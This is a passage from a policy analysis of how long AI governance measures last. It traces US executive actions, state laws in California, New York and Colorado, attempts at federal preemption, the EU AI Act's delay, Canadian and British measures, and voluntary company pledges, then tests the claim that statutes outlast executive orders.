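The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop standards for them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. No statute required the institute to exist, so the administration that took office in January 2025 could have closed it.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission put more weight on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign AI systems, and resisting foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. Testing continued, and in September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less secure than American models.

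This is a case of partial survival. The government kept people who knew how to test models, which made it easier to return to testing in 2026. But the centre had lost its remit for broader safety work, and Trump's June 2026 order let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover. Congress has not settled who should run safety tests. In September, Stan reported that the senators drafting a bill were still divided over it.

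#### The chip diffusion rule

The least durable commitment in the table is the rule the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule therefore lost its effect before any formal repeal. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the procedures that govern other regulations, so opponents could not demand better reasons for the change, as insurers had done over airbags in the Supreme Court case *State Farm*.

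The timing also hurt the rule, since few companies had spent money on complying. Nvidia and other chip suppliers wanted it repealed. The older restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which date from October 2022, had bipartisan support and remained in place, although Trump later loosened them for particular chips.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 is the clearest success among the American statutes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who disclose dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

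SB 53 does not set a minimum safety standard, however, and it lets developers rewrite their plans if they publish the new version with reasons. A company must therefore follow its current plan but can replace it with a weaker one. Nothing in SB 53 prevented Anthropic from dropping its unilateral pause commitment in the law's second month.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule close to the danger test used as an example earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines and remove this ban, the part of the bill that most resembled a binding safety test. Trump had issued an order against state AI laws about a week before she signed, so federal opposition did not stop the act. Its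 duties start on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's AI law dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, so it is only a rough guide to what might happen to a law on dangerous models. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 he signed a bill delaying it until the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in court. Colorado replaced it on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast.

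The replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, a chance to correct errors, and human review, according to Gaikwad and colleagues. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado replaced its law without a change of government. The same governor, Jared Polis, signed the original law, the delay and the replacement, and Democrats controlled the legislature throughout. Polis had asked for changes from the start, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a revision that would have happened anyway. The delay also made the original law easier to replace, because almost nobody had yet built a business or a compliance department around it, and nobody could point to a person it had helped.

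### The attempts to preempt state laws

Congress could displace all of these laws at once, and Republican leaders have been trying to do this since spring 2025. The administration has looked for ways to displace them without Congress.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | The House passed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
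| November to December 2025 | A clause in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, creating a Justice Department task force to sue states | No court had ruled on its preemption claims by late November 2026 |
| June 2026 | A House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
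| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law overrides some state AI rules | Still a proposal in late November |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft that would override state AI laws | Not enacted |

Less than five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote, Republicans were circulating new wording, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to attach it to the defence bill, but Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

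Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days after Scalise's remark. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". Senator Marsha Blackburn released a Republican draft that month, and House Democrats introduced a bill to protect the states' powers (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* covers both).

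#### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious bipartisan attempt on 4 June 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act days after Trump's order on voluntary testing (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to disclose information about them and obtain a form of outside audit (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

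Supporters of safety rules therefore had to decide whether federal duties with some statutory protection were worth a three-year loss of the states' power to legislate. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, with almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). LawAI, a research institute, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

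#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California and New York acts, and a similar one from Illinois, as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force.

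The July bill is worth examining because its federal duties and its preemption clause would age differently. A hostile administration could weaken the duties in several ways without asking Congress:

- The official in charge would be an under secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary.
- That official could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation, which would exempt more developers. The summary mentions no matching power to lower them.
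- Only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other federal official could act on those grounds.

Any developer that a state tried to regulate could raise the preemption clause as a defence in court, without help from the administration. A later government could therefore leave the federal duties unenforced while companies used the same act to block state rules on the same subjects.

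The bill contains some protection against this. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could still decline to act, although Congress would receive regular reports on how the emergency power was used.

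#### From the Senate draft to the midterms

Meanwhile, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate version. Stan reported that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let companies go to court if the government blocked a model. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By early December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

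In October leading Democrats published plans of their own, including a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers and a Senate framework on catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The outline adopted what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws.

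A federal floor that left state law in place would make the arrangement more durable, because either government could keep a duty on developers in force. For illustration, a federal duty might have a 50 per cent chance of losing its effect under the next president, and a similar state duty a 20 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both duties fail is 10 per cent. If the federal law displaces the state one, the chance of having no working duty is 50 per cent.

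Industry objects to the cost of this arrangement. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, said on 1 December that conflicting state laws could drive smaller services out of some states, and that companies need a consistent national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied to the idea of a temporary freeze that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Even with a federal minimum standard, people could still disagree about which of two different laws offers better protection.

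The change of majority has improved the state laws' prospects, but a federal bill must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

#### Pressure without preemption

The administration has had more success pressuring states directly. Fiefia's own bill would have made AI companies publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, much as California's law does. No federal law stopped Utah from passing the bill, but it died in the Utah Senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

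Fiefia has since defeated a sitting state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. A president can discourage a state from acting for a year or so in this way, but the bill's supporters can try again each session. An act of Congress would have blocked the bill for as long as the act remained in force.

### Europe, Canada and Britain

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few uses began in February 2025. In August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had to start documenting them, and developers of the most powerful ones also had to assess and reduce serious risks. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to take effect in August 2026.

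The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, and the Commission began to worry more about European companies falling behind. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were also late. In 2026, a regulation amending the AI Act delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It did not repeal them, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models continued.

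Weakening a statute by delaying it is politically easier than repealing it, because legislators who support its aims can also vote for a delay. Delay also leaves it uncertain whether the duties will ever take effect. Companies that prepared for August 2026 lost part of the benefit of doing so, and those that did not prepare now have a reason to expect another postponement. If the duties begin on time in 2027, the delay will have done little harm to a law that may last decades, but a second delay would make the original commitment much less believable.

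Canada shows a different risk, that a proposed statute may never pass. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill, to regulate private companies' high-impact systems. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended the bill. The Liberals won the election that April under Mark Carney, but the new AI minister said the government would not simply bring back the old bill.

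An older executive directive survived. Since 2019 it has required federal departments to assess the effects of automated decision systems and to give people notice, explanations and ways to challenge decisions. Cabinet ministers can amend it without Parliament's approval, and they have revised it several times but kept it. It has been in force only under Liberal governments, so nobody knows whether a government opposed to it would keep it. It also covers only the government's own systems, which made it easier to adopt than the failed bill.

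Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour took power the following July. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and away from bias. The institute continued to test frontier models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) includes it among the AI governance arrangements operating in 2026.

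Labour's manifesto had also promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but a year after the election it had introduced no bill to create them. So the institute, like its American counterpart, kept its staff and expertise through a change of government without a statute to protect it. Ministers of any party want to know what powerful models can do, and testing gives them this information without forcing a company to do anything. The institutes' survival is therefore weak evidence of whether governments would keep a body that could block a release.

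### Company policies without outside enforcement

Company policies are a useful baseline because only the company's own interests, staff and reputation keep them in force. Rost describes frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems, though California's law now backs some of them.

Google pledged in June 2018 not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump's inauguration, it published new principles without that pledge. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and said that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security.

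The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, through the changes from Trump to Biden and back. Anthropic's original pause commitment lasted two years and five months. Both outlived Executive Order 14110, which lasted less than 15 months. An opponent who wins an election can revoke an order on a known date, while a company can keep an unenforceable promise for years if it would lose more in staff or reputation by breaking it than it would gain.

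Both companies changed their policies without an order from the new administration. Google's decision coincided with Trump's return, but Google executives cited competition, and the market for military AI had been growing for years. Anthropic gave similar reasons for its change, in a year when it was also refusing to give up its two limits on military use. A company can therefore abandon one rule because of competition even while it defends another that it values against a hostile government.

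### Testing the claim that form decides duration

For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad and colleagues studied 49 documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. The title uses two Sanskrit terms that Amartya Sen applied to justice: niti, meaning formal rules and institutions, and nyaya, meaning what those rules deliver to people. The study found that North Carolina had done more to make its AI systems visible to officials than to help the people affected. For example, agencies must notify people whom an AI system may affect, but the policy creates no enforceable right.

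The claim about duration, which comes from the paper's discussion of cases outside North Carolina, has some support. Trump could end Biden's order with a signature, and the notice duty in the budget office's memorandum ended soon afterwards. Congress and the courts have left California's law alone, and none of the four statutes in the table has ended without a replacement.

But the paper's own examples also count against the claim. Inventories and notice both rested on executive instruments, yet only the inventories persisted. Their form cannot explain the difference unless one counts the statute that Congress passed in 2022 to support the inventories. The 2025 memorandum also preserved appeals, another executive protection. Canada's directive has outlasted the bill that would have gone further.

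A more serious problem is that the claim is based on how long a protection's text is on the books, including any time before its duties begin, when they benefit no one. The next table counts the months during which some of the duties applied, up to early December 2026.

| Duty | Form | Months in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian departments' duties on automated decisions | Executive | About 80 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Statute | 16 |
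| Reports on the largest models under Biden's order | Executive | About 12 |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | 11 |
| Notice to people affected by US agencies' AI | Executive | About 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute | 0 |
| Colorado's original AI Act | Statute | 0 |
| EU duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | Statute | 0 |

Biden's revoked order produced about a year of reports, while Colorado's original statute was law for two years but never applied to anyone. The count favours executive action because it stops in 2026, and New York's law and the postponed European duties could overtake every American order in the table if they remain in effect for a few years. Even an active duty may achieve little, since Gaikwad and colleagues cite an earlier review that could verify agencies' implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

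The comparison is also unfair to executive instruments because Biden's order, the memorandum and the chip rule all came under a president from the other party who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. No statute in the table has faced a similar change of leadership in the government that enacted it. California's and New York's laws have faced pressure from Washington, which cannot repeal them without Congress, and the European amendments came from institutions that still broadly supported the act.

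The number of cases is too small for a statistical test. If Colorado's replacement counts as an amendment, none of the four statutes was repealed outright. Even if the four were a random sample, a true repeal rate of 50 per cent over the same period would produce that result one time in 16. Counting Colorado as a repeal would raise the observed rate from zero to 25 per cent.

The record supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Statutes have so far been harder to remove than executive orders, but legislators have found it easy to postpone or soften them before they take effect. Statutes therefore seem especially vulnerable between enactment and the date their first requirements apply, as the chip diffusion rule was in the equivalent period.

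Better evidence may come soon. New York's act and Colorado's replacement law both take effect on 1 January 2027, and later that month California and Colorado will each have a new governor.
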